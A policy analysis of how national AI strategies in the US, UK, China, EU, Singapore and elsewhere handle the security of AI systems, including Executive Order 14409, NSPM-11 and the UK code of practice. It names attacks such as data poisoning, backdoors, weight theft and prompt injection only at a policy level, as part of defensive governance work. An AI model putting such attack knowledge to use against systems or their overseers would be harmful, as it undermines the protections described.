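Drafting guides could spread an omission in a similar way. UNIDIR's draft guide for strategies on AI in security and defence has 66 headings on the substance of a strategy, under twelve topics. None of them is about protecting AI systems from theft or tampering, although one would expect the guide to give AI security more space than a guide for civilian ministries would. The headings do cover gender bias, synthetic data, sales to foreign governments and what to do with a system at the end of its life.

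UNIDIR's draft guidelines for defence ministries have no heading on attacks against AI systems. The nearest headings cover data hygiene, intellectual property, incident recording, stress tests and lessons from cybersecurity. Advice on attackers could fit under any of these, but a drafter who used the headings as a checklist could finish without asking who might poison a model. UNIDIR invited comments on the draft, so it could easily close the gap by adding a heading. This is only one guide, written for defence ministries, so it is weak evidence about the guides that civilian ministries use.

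### Security inside "trustworthy AI"

Officials may believe they have already covered security when they promise trustworthy AI. Nearly all the strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's survey include ethical use as a principle, which regularly covers privacy, transparency and trust. *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy blog, points out that standards bodies and the drafters of the EU's AI Act treat "safe and secure AI" as a foundation of trustworthy AI. An official who has read those texts has little reason to add a separate section on security. If this explanation is right, strategies should use the word "secure" often but rarely discuss attackers.

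"Trustworthy AI" is the central idea of Japan's first AI plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The government wants to achieve it through appropriate practice, "starting with transparency, fairness, and safety". The plan lists misjudgements and false outputs as technical risks, bias and privacy violations among the social risks, and cyberattacks as a national security risk, but it does not list model theft or data poisoning. The Cabinet Office also acknowledges in one sentence that AI safety and AI-enabled attacks are new challenges for cybersecurity, and promises "appropriate measures".

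Canada's strategy also fits this explanation, since its heading closest to security combines "safe" with "trustworthy". The US plan does not, because it has separate items for secure systems. The texts support this explanation well, but it shows how they come to omit security better than it explains why governments chose to omit it. A government that cared strongly about attackers would probably notice that the "trustworthy" heading did not cover them.

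### Secret policy

A government may protect AI systems but keep its plans secret. This is the hardest explanation to test, because a secret policy leaves the same public record as no policy. UNIDIR's procedural guidelines include a step for drafters called "Classification: To Publish or Not Publish?". UNIDIR also gives reasons to publish, including allowing public oversight and making the government's intentions clear to other states.

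Secrecy could easily explain why a strategy leaves out details, such as which companies' weights an intelligence agency helps to guard and how, but it is a poor explanation for not mentioning AI security at all. An attacker learns nothing useful from Kenya's promise to safeguard AI models. The United States has more classified AI work than most countries, and it still published both its definition of AI security and its promise to secure models. If a country with a small intelligence service and no frontier developer publishes nothing on the subject, it more likely has no policy than a secret one.

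### Immature standards and defences

A ministry cannot tell companies to follow a standard that does not exist. The OECD blog post, from around late 2023, cites a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 businesses had no suitable tools for securing their machine-learning systems, and it mentions a shortage of specialists. Some of the post's material comes from AIShield, which sells AI security products and so had a commercial reason to stress the gap. Official guidance has grown since then, but much of it is recent or provisional. NIST's Cyber AI Profile was still a preliminary draft in December 2025, and Japan was consulting on its technical guidelines in early 2026.

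Governments make commitments in other immature fields, so immaturity does not explain why few strategies have a section on the security of AI systems. Almost every strategy promises ethical AI, though there is no agreed way to measure it. The science of testing models for dangerous behaviour is also young, yet Canada funds an institute for AI safety. Japan's first plan promised to roughly double the staff of its own institute, using the UK's AI Security Institute, which had about 200 people, as the benchmark.

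Immature defences are a good reason for vague requirements, but they don't explain why a strategy would set no security goal at all. A government without a standard can promise to write one, as the White House did for AI assurance, or promise audits, research or a place to report attacks. UNIDIR advises governments to treat a strategy as a first step that they will refine, rather than aim for perfection.

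### Who pays for protection and who bears the loss

Developers pay to protect their models, but much of the damage from a theft may fall on other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theft of one model's weights would cost its developer $100 million in lost business and cost others $400 million through fraud and attacks by criminals using the stolen copy. Without extra protection, the chance of theft is 10 per cent a year. The developer can buy a basic package of security measures and then add a stronger one.

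| | Yearly cost | Chance of theft | Expected saving, developer | Expected saving, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measures | $3 million | Falls from 10% to 5% | $5 million | $20 million |
| Stronger measures on top | $10 million | Falls from 5% to 1% | $4 million | $16 million |

The developer buys the basic measures because they cost $3 million and save it $5 million. It doesn't buy the stronger ones, which would cost $10 million and save it only $4 million, even though they would save the developer and everyone else a total of $20 million. Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an externality. The government could correct this one by requiring the stronger measures, by paying more than $6 million of their yearly cost, or by making the developer liable for other people's losses.

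The argument so far is a reason to put AI security into a national strategy. One possible reason governments still leave it out is political. The $10 million cost would fall on a few companies that know who they are and can threaten to invest elsewhere, while the people who would gain $16 million don't know they are at risk. A government is also unlikely to announce new costs for AI companies in a strategy meant to attract AI investment.

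Where the losses fall may also matter. If people abroad would bear $300 million of the $400 million loss, the stronger measures would save only $8 million at home: $4 million for the developer and $4 million for other residents. A government that counted only losses at home would then reject the measures even though the world would gain from them, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to act.

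Real documents show some of the same reluctance. Goodwin reads the two American documents of March 2026 as moving responsibility for AI and cyber risks to companies. The Cyber Strategy objects to cyber defence as "a costly checklist" and promises to reduce the burden of complying with regulations. But the White House did name AI models as something to secure, so concern about cost cannot have kept the subject out. Such concern explains the lack of binding requirements much better than the lack of a goal, and it explains little about countries that only buy AI from abroad.

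### Which explanations fit which countries

Countries that mainly buy AI most likely leave out a section on AI security because they have no model worth stealing and rely on older strategies or regional blueprints. Their governments may not have considered that a purchased system still needs protection from poisoned data and prompt injection. Secrecy and the cost to developers are the least important reasons in these countries.

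Japan and France have AI industries to protect and established cyber agencies, so their strategies more likely lack a security section because of how they divide work between ministries and documents. In Japan, the broad idea of trustworthy AI has also taken the place of a separate section on security. Canada's omission is harder to explain because the country has a frontier AI developer. Its strategy treats security as part of trust and strongly emphasizes freedom from foreign control, and both explain part of the omission.

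The United States is a different case because its government has written about AI security several times. However, its promises lack dates, funding and obligations, most plausibly because the government prefers light regulation.

These judgements are based on a handful of texts. Interviewing the officials who wrote the strategies, or comparing successive drafts, would help distinguish between the explanations much better than counting published documents again.

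### Signs of change in 2026

The Japanese government promised in December 2025 to revise its AI plan about once a year, and had a second plan by July 2026. The Cabinet Office attributed the revision to the rapid spread of AI agents. The new plan gives far more space to cybersecurity than the first, and describes attacks in which an agent finds a weakness, works out how to exploit it and adjusts its method without human help. As part of a package called Project YATA-Shield, the government promises to inspect its critical systems using frontier models and to warn operators of critical infrastructure.

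Only a small part of the new text is about protecting AI itself. The AI Safety Institute is to help write guidelines for safety and security in developing and using AI, including agents, and to collect and share "AI vulnerability information" from other countries. The phrase could mean weaknesses in AI systems or weaknesses that AI has found in other software. The promise to share this information is in the introduction to the governance chapter. The list of specific initiatives that follows, most with a lead ministry marked, includes only a more general promise to share information in a crisis.

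Elsewhere, too, the new attention has gone mostly to what attackers can do with AI. Goodwin connects the public interest in offensive cyber operations with the announcement of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber. On 30 April 2026, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale, the French prime minister announced a national authority for digital matters and AI, among measures to counter cyber threats to the state's infrastructure. Because it would cover both subjects, the authority might close the gap between France's two strategies, if its mandate includes attacks on AI systems. Canada's new strategy, published five weeks after the French announcement, also emphasizes threats from AI.

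## Choosing where the goal sits and who is responsible

A government that has decided to protect AI systems still has to choose which document will contain the goal and which office will be responsible for it. This choice determines who can be required to meet the goal. A president can quickly order government agencies to act, but usually needs a law to require the same of a company.

### Five places to put it

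The AI strategy is the obvious place for a security goal, because officials use it to plan spending on data and computing power and can build in protection before anyone signs a contract. But the ministry in charge often has no security staff and no authority over the agencies that do, so the goal stays an aspiration. Outsiders can usually predict this because the strategy names no body responsible for the goal, and later progress reports cover investment and adoption but not security.

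A cybersecurity strategy gives the goal to people who already respond to break-ins and know the companies involved. They can start at once, because much of what an AI system needs is ordinary cybersecurity. But a cyber agency may treat a model as just another piece of software, and guard the weights file without checking who could edit the training data. If all its advice on AI is about phishing and automated hacking, probably nobody there is working on protecting models. The agency may also be short-staffed. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for specialists thinking of joining the government, notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

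A national security directive is an instruction from a head of government to the security agencies. It can set deadlines of a few weeks and keep details that would help an attacker in a secret annex. However, it does little for a hospital or a bank, and the next leader can replace it. The usual sign that a directive is failing is that a deadline passes with nothing made public.

Only a law can reliably impose duties on private companies and back them with penalties, and a law normally outlasts the government that passed it. But legislation can take years, and legislators may include a list of attacks that is out of date by the time the duties apply. Warning signs include slipping start dates and duties that depend on unfinished technical standards.

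Some governments have also set up a specialised institute to study and test advanced models. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create one. LawAI, a legal research organisation, traces the decision to a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. An institute can hire researchers a ministry would struggle to attract, and companies may show it things they would hide from a regulator. But it generally can't make anyone follow its advice, and a minister can often rename or redirect it without asking the legislature. So it may keep publishing test results that no other agency uses.

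Most governments end up using several of these places at once, so they also have to decide which office has the last word.

### An American order with "security" in its title

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about protecting other systems from attackers who use AI. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and officials were worried about what such models could do to banks and power companies.

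Section 2 of the order gave the agencies responsible for military, intelligence and civilian networks 30 days to start strengthening their defences. It also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 4 prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These sections correspond to Defend and Thwart in NIST's draft profile.

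The opening statement of policy includes protecting American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries, but none of the actions that follow requires developers to secure their own models or helps them do so.

Section 3 comes closest. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and helps to protect classified networks, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. It also required three departments, acting partly through the NSA and CISA, to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders are AI security in the strict sense, but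 they apply only to the government's access.

According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the director of the National Economic Council had earlier suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the administration seemed to consider requiring companies to share their models before release. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. The final order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

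### The unpublished framework

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline for the framework, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that it would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

Public information about security during the 30-day review comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that the models would stay in high-security environments, few employees would have access, and detailed logs would record who had used the models. If the account is right, these measures are concrete in a way that the order itself is not. But they would protect a model for a month at most, and the people briefed described no similar requirements for the developer's own servers, where the weights remain before and after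 the review.

The definition of a covered model also seems to have changed. Under the order, a model qualifies if it passes the NSA's threshold for cyber capabilities. Under the framework, according to Axios, it must be closed-source, be state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, and the last two criteria are not clearly defined. An open-weight model could therefore pass the NSA's test and still fall outside the framework. Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense for a programme that guards secret copies, since anyone can download the weights after release, but it leaves the strongest Chinese open models unaddressed. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a consultant who considers the framework the wrong tool for those models because it depends on companies that want to cooperate with the US government.

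Even the companies involved in the process may have trouble following it. They sent back edits on a draft, but when officials showed them the final version in early August, the companies could not scan or photograph it. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that they have been working largely from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies that they know what it means. A company trying to protect its model exactly as the framework requires would have no text to check its measures against.

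### Whether the framework amounts to a licence

Critics from different political camps argue that the framework is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, bases this argument on three events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July, news came that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from FAI, a think tank on the right, had already concluded in June that the testing programme was really a system of compulsory approval.

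*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare in October, makes the same argument as the first piece, describing a "de facto" licensing system whose rules nobody has published. Conner wrote both articles, so they represent one opinion.

The critics are wrong about the text of the order, which rules out a licence. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that courts would have quickly stopped any attempt. But the pressure on Anthropic came through export controls, which the order doesn't mention. A developer that has just seen a competitor lose access to its market has a strong reason to agree to the next request, even if the order allows it to refuse.

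All three events happened before the White House finished the framework, so they are stronger evidence of how the administration used its other powers that summer than of how the framework has worked since. A better test would be what happened to a company that declined to submit a model and then released it. If the company faced no consequences, the framework would be voluntary in practice too.

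The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one president having that power under rules that aren't public, because he could hold back one company's model and allow a competitor's. It wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

The dispute shows why the scope of a national strategy matters. A government can help developers protect their models without deciding when they may release them. If one programme does both, companies may turn down the help to avoid government control over their releases.

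### NSPM-11 and its deadlines

NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security bodies, followed on 5 June and replaced the Biden administration's NSM-25. The full name of NSM-25, as recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, included "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence". NSPM-11 has no such phrase in its subject line, but it does more for AI security than the order signed three days earlier.

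The assurance pillar, which contains the duty to protect AI systems, also treats suppliers as a possible threat. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, link this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The clause protects the availability of AI systems, including against a supplier that may simply disagree with the government.

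Section 5(e), the most important part for AI security, required a joint strategy within 120 days, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices" for the national security bodies. The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense) and the NSA director share the lead. Three more departments help coordinate, and four White House officials review the result before publication. Shared leadership can bring in more expertise, but it also lets each leader wait for the others to act.

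The table shows what outsiders can learn about the main deadlines in both documents.

| Task | Due in 2026 | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Order: classified test of cyber capabilities | 1 August | Little, because the test is secret |
| Order: voluntary framework | 1 August | Finished, according to the White House; text unpublished |
| NSPM-11: update of the directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Still pending in late July |
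| NSPM-11: classified annex | 3 September | Nothing, by design |
| NSPM-11, section 5(e): baseline AI security practices | 3 October | Unclear; internal review comes before publication |
| NSPM-11, section 5(f): standard methods for testing AI systems | 3 October | Unclear; publication only "where appropriate" |

The framework is the only item the White House is known to have announced as complete. It is unclear whether the agencies met the section 5(e) deadline, and the wording makes this hard to check. The White House set no deadline for reviewing or publishing the strategy, so it can remain under review for months without anyone missing a deadline. A drafter who wants the public to be able to check should make the deadline apply to publication.

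In mid-October, about two weeks after the deadline, NSA (2026) announced guidance, written with CISA and others, on preparing for and managing incidents related to "super intelligence". This guidance could easily be mistaken for the missing document, but the announcement's title does not link it to section 5(e), and advice on handling incidents differs from a set of minimum practices.

Once baseline practices exist, the agencies do have a way to enforce them on classified and military networks. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) describes a separate June policy that re-established the Committee on National Security Systems and made the NSA director the national manager for those networks. Baidwan (2026), in *NSPM-12*, points out that the committee can issue binding directives and that the national manager can send emergency guidance directly to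 agency heads. He calls this a structure "with real accountability behind it". Baidwan is the security chief of a company that sells secure cloud platforms, so he has a commercial interest in agencies taking the rules seriously, but AI strategies usually lack the kind of powers he describes.

Opinions differ on how much NSPM-11 changed. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with NSM-25 than change, and his main doubt is whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the new memorandum brings testing inside the security agencies. He wants Congress to write the assurance rules into law and fund them. The replacement of NSM-25 supports his proposal, since it took only the president's signature. In *White House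 Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

### The missing role for CAISI

The AI Action Plan gave NIST's AI centre, CAISI (formerly the US AI Safety Institute), a role in helping developers protect their innovations. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. A month later, neither the order nor NSPM-11 mentioned CAISI.

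Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that CAISI had to take down its announcement soon after publishing it, while the White House was still working on the order. The Commerce Department declined to explain why the order gave the centre no role. The department itself has a small role in the order, which requires the other agencies to consult it through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, but NSPM-11 gives it none. OpenAI and others in the industry argued publicly for keeping evaluations at CAISI.

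The case for the NSA is that it has some of the government's best technical specialists, knows how foreign intelligence services work, and can handle classified tests. But a spy agency will publish less, and foreign customers may not believe its assurances about American models. Companies might also hesitate to show it the weaknesses in their defences, since part of its work is to exploit weaknesses in other people's systems.

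The division of work has kept changing. Horizon observed that the Treasury had hardly any role in AI policy six months before the order gave it two large tasks, and that Commerce became more important again within weeks, when it applied export controls to a model. The NSA's partners for the October guidance included a NIST body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name suggests that CAISI, or a successor, is involved again. A company deciding which civilian office to call about protecting its models could reasonably have chosen a different one in May, June and October.

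### The United Kingdom

Britain divides the work between a cyber agency, a ministry and an institute. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting AI systems. In November 2023 it published guidelines for secure AI development with CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued the voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI. The government's main growth document, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, is mostly about computing power, data, skills and adoption.

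Britain's AI Security Institute works mostly on AI safety, in the sense used here, rather than AI security. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The risks it focuses on count as AI safety because they are mostly harms that people cause with an intact model. Its research on how easily users can break through a model's safeguards is closer to AI security. The new name could easily mislead readers into thinking that the institute was created to protect models from theft and tampering.

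The clear strength of the British arrangement is that the NCSC has technical staff, a public role and access to secret intelligence, so a company can get advice based on classified knowledge without having to read anything classified. Its weakness is that no single document brings together the NCSC's advice, the ministry's code and the institute's findings. If these came to differ, a small company would have to work out for itself which to follow. Britain also founded a Laboratory for AI Security Research in 2024, with an initial £8.22 million of government money. That is small compared with the country's spending on AI computing, but it is at least specifically for AI security.

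### China

Much of China's policy on protecting AI systems is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 a year later. The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security", so the title could refer to either.

The framework covers both AI security and AI safety. It separates risks that arise from the technology itself from risks that arise when people use it, and pairs them with countermeasures. The technical risks include poisoned training data, backdoors, and the theft or alteration of a model's parameters, which are security risks by any definition. Other technical risks, such as unreliable outputs and discrimination, are safety risks. Version 2.0 gives more attention to open-source models and to the danger that people lose control of AI.

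Covering everything in one catalogue makes it hard to leave out a kind of attack, as France's two strategies may have done. The disadvantage is that the framework only offers guidance to developers, service providers and users, so a developer does not break the law by ignoring a recommendation. Separate standards contain more precise requirements, such as the inspections for backdoors in the standard on generative AI services.

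China also amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The changes, which took effect on 1 January 2026, include the law's first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It also encourages the use of AI in cyber defence, but it creates no specific duty to protect a model's weights or training data. Companies still have the law's general duties to secure their networks, which would cover a server that holds a model, but probably not poisoned examples collected from the public internet. The article gives regulators a firmer basis for later rules, which will determine how much protection models get.

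### The European Union

The European Union keeps its plan for growth and its binding rules in separate documents. The security duties are in the AI Act, where Article 15 covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems and other provisions cover the most powerful general-purpose models. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 is about computing infrastructure, data, skills, adoption and simpler regulation, so someone who ran the seven-line test on this plan alone would wrongly conclude that the EU has little interest in AI security.

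This arrangement has two large advantages. First, the duties apply to private companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, and they remain in force when the Commission writes its next growth plan. Second, each kind of system has an identifiable supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems.

But Axios reported in June 2026 that the EU had delayed enforcement of key parts of the act after companies complained that it could hold back innovation. It also reported warnings that the law could fall behind what AI agents can do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied that the act is technology-neutral and already covers agents. She may well be right about its scope, but a duty that covers agents in principle doesn't yet specify how a developer should defend one against prompt injection.

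The European delay was at least public. Companies lobbied for it openly, and anyone can compare the old dates with the new ones. If an American agency is late with its baseline practices, there may be no public dates to compare.

### Singapore

Singapore's second National AI Strategy, from December 2023, gives AI security its own heading but not a pillar. One of the strategy's 15 numbered actions is to raise the security and resilience baseline for AI.

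In October 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published technical guidelines on securing AI systems, with a companion guide of practical measures. A year later it consulted on an addendum about agents. The documents cover a system from planning to disposal and address attacks such as poisoning as well as ordinary break-ins. They are voluntary, so publishing them does not show that Singaporean companies are better protected.

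Singapore's sequence is easy to copy. Officials announced a goal in the strategy, and a competent agency turned it into guidance, then updated the guidance when the technology changed, without waiting for the next strategy. Following it may have been easier in Singapore because the country is small and its ministries coordinate closely.

Japan, South Korea and Australia each have an AI plan or law, a security body and an institute, but connect them less clearly.

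| | Main AI document | Who handles security | Institute | Likely weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Second AI Basic Plan, 2026 | National Cybersecurity Office; the internal affairs ministry drafts technical guidelines | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Guidelines sit outside the plan |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | National Intelligence Service for public bodies; the science ministry for much of the private sector | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Public and private systems have different overseers |
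| Australia | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Australian Signals Directorate | AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025 | Good advice that few organisations have to follow |

All three countries called their institutes "safety" institutes and gave the detailed work on attackers to other bodies. This division is reasonable if the institutes and those bodies talk to each other. An institute that tests a model for dangerous abilities may be the first to notice a backdoor, so it needs to know whom to tell.

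### Should AI security have its own pillar?

The simplest argument for a separate pillar is visibility. NSPM-11 and the US AI Action Plan both put some of their AI security measures under other headings. A pillar shows legislators and journalists where to look, and a later government that loses interest has to remove it publicly. But a heading does not guarantee content. Executive Order 14409 has "security" in its title but does little to protect AI models. A listed action like Singapore's is also nearly as easy to find as a pillar.

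Pillars tend to be too broad for one owner, although supporters also expect them to bring an owner and a budget. Canada's first pillar ranges from fraud prevention to a safety institute, and its money is allocated to individual actions. Ministries do fight harder for a programme that carries their name, but if officials want one agency to be responsible, they have to name that agency in the action, whether or not there's a pillar above it.

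Opponents worry about duplication. A bank that already follows the cyber agency's rules might receive a second set from the AI ministry, with different words for the same login checks. Drafters can avoid this by referring to the existing rules and adding only what is particular to AI, such as checks on training data. If rules are duplicated, companies complain until someone fixes the problem. It seems a more serious risk that two ministries will each leave a subject to the other, because nobody complains about the gap.

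Secrecy is a stronger objection to giving security its own pillar. A pillar would probably give intelligence agencies a larger say, and they classify things by habit. The American framework shows how far secrecy can go, but there it came with an executive order and a classified test, not with a pillar, and officials could have kept the test secret while publishing the rest. Tech Policy Press suggests a workable compromise in which the benchmarks for attacking a model stay classified, but the government publishes a screen based on computing power or capability so that developers know whether a review applies to them.

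The most serious objection is that the security label spreads to other AI issues. A commentary from RUSI, a defence think tank in London, warns against treating all of AI as a security matter. Once officials do that, it becomes easier to justify restrictions on foreign students, open research and published models, and harder to get attention for harms that involve no enemy. Britain's institute dropped its work on bias when it changed its name. In the United States, concern about one model's capabilities led within weeks to government influence over when companies release other models.

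A narrow definition would limit much of this. If the pillar covers only attacks on AI systems, it gives nobody a reason to control what people publish or study, and bias stays under safety or ethics. The definition won't be enough by itself, though, because ministers will be tempted to put other things under "security" to attract money. A list of what the pillar does not cover would help, as would a requirement to name the AI system that each action protects.

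For most countries, one action on AI security in the AI strategy is probably enough, with the national cyber agency as its owner and a matching sentence in the cybersecurity strategy. This gives most of the visibility of a separate pillar with less of the risk. A pillar makes more sense for a country with frontier developers or a large state AI programme, where model weights, data and computing centres need different measures from different agencies. Drafters can check whether they need a pillar by writing the actions first. If they can't find three that each have an owner and a date, the pillar would have little content.

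## Setting minimum security requirements for AI systems

A national strategy can promise to make AI more secure and name an agency to do it without telling a hospital or a software company what it has to do. Governments therefore set baseline requirements, the minimum security practices they expect of every AI system in scope, however capable. Britain's requirements are a useful first example because they are short and assign each duty to someone. European standards bodies have since adopted almost the same text.

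### The UK code of practice

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. In a consultation the year before, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for individual principles ranged from 83 to 90 per cent. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these figures don't predict how many companies would follow the code.

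The code places most of its duties on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it in their own infrastructure, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. One organisation can have several roles. A bank that trains and runs its own fraud detector, for example, is both developer and operator. The code leaves out research systems that nobody will deploy, and probably also companies that sell models without developing or deploying them.

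| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | An important duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, custodians | Train staff according to their roles |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | Give the system only the permissions it needs |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | Tell operators about threats the developer can't resolve |
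| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | Back up human oversight with technical measures |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, custodians | Keep an inventory of models, data and connections |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | Write and test an incident plan |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, custodians | Justify in writing any poorly documented component |
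| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | Record where public training data came from |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | Test before release, and again before deployment |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | Mostly operators | Explain how the system uses their data and where it may fail |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | Developers, operators | Supply security updates and pass them on |
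| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | Log what the system and its users do |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | Delete data and settings securely |

The principles contain 72 provisions, of which 49 are requirements (marked "shall") and 23 are recommendations (marked "should"). Operators must keep logs and developers must test a system before releasing it, but analysing the logs and using independent testers are only recommended, so an organisation could meet every requirement without doing either.

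Much of the code is ordinary cybersecurity, and the government describes it as an addendum to its general code for software. A few provisions are specific to AI. Developers are to record the web address and date of the public data they collect, so they can later check whether a reported poisoning attack reached their training set. They are also to publish cryptographic hashes of model components, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file, so that recipients can tell whether anyone has swapped a component. If outsiders can query a model, its developer is to limit how fast they can do so.

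The code's wording is loose on the points where organisations differ most. It requires developers whose model weights may be confidential to give them "proportionate protections", which is enough for a small firm but gives little guidance to a company protecting one of the most capable models. The code also warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied the controls.

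### How it became a European standard

The British government planned from the start to submit the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation. *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*, a note by the law firm Hunton, lists the two ETSI documents that were to follow, a technical specification and a guide with examples. ETSI published the specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure among national standards bodies, ETSI adopted the text on 8 December as a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

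Because the specification had become a standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any of their own standards that conflicted with it. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025.

ETSI changed little in the provisions but added an explanation of how the roles correspond to those in the EU's AI Act. Under the act, a developer can be a "provider" and an operator can be a "deployer", and an operator who changes the system can also become a provider. A ministry that buys a model and has it adapted could therefore take on a provider's legal duties without realising it.

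Following the ETSI standard does not in itself mean that a company complies with the act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation for the standard. Companies can presume that they comply with the act only if they follow harmonised standards, which the European Commission has to reference in the EU's Official Journal. The ETSI standard is still convenient for a government that has no baseline yet, because it is free, has a companion document on assessing conformity, and can be referred to in one line of a strategy.

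### Europe, the United States and Singapore

Article 15 of the AI Act makes cybersecurity a legal duty only for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help decide who receives benefits. Providers must make these systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, that includes measures against poisoned data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't listed by name, though it fits under inputs designed to cause mistakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

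The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, a European government that wants to require minimum security in these systems has to rely on other laws or its contracts.

NIST builds on cybersecurity rules that organisations already know. Its draft Cyber AI Profile starts from the outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework, such as knowing what equipment an organisation owns or noticing an intrusion. For each outcome, it explains what AI changes and how urgent the matter is. NIST's control overlays are more specific. Federal agencies have to choose controls from NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a ready-made selection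 adapted to one situation. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. Federal agencies already have staff and forms for the catalogue, so an overlay adds relatively little work for them. A small company that has never used the catalogue would find the British code much easier.

Singapore's guidelines follow the same life-cycle stages as the British code, and their addendum on agents adds a method for placing controls. The system's owner maps the agent's workflow, identifies where untrusted content enters and which sensitive actions it could reach, and puts controls on the paths between them. This method is more useful to an engineer than a general instruction to limit permissions.

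| | UK code and ETSI standard | AI Act, Article 15 | NIST profile and overlays | Singapore's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with fines | Voluntary for companies; agencies must use the underlying catalogue | Voluntary |
| Systems | Any meant for use | High-risk only | Any | Any |
| Form | Duties by role | A result to achieve | Results, and controls to choose from | Measures by life stage |
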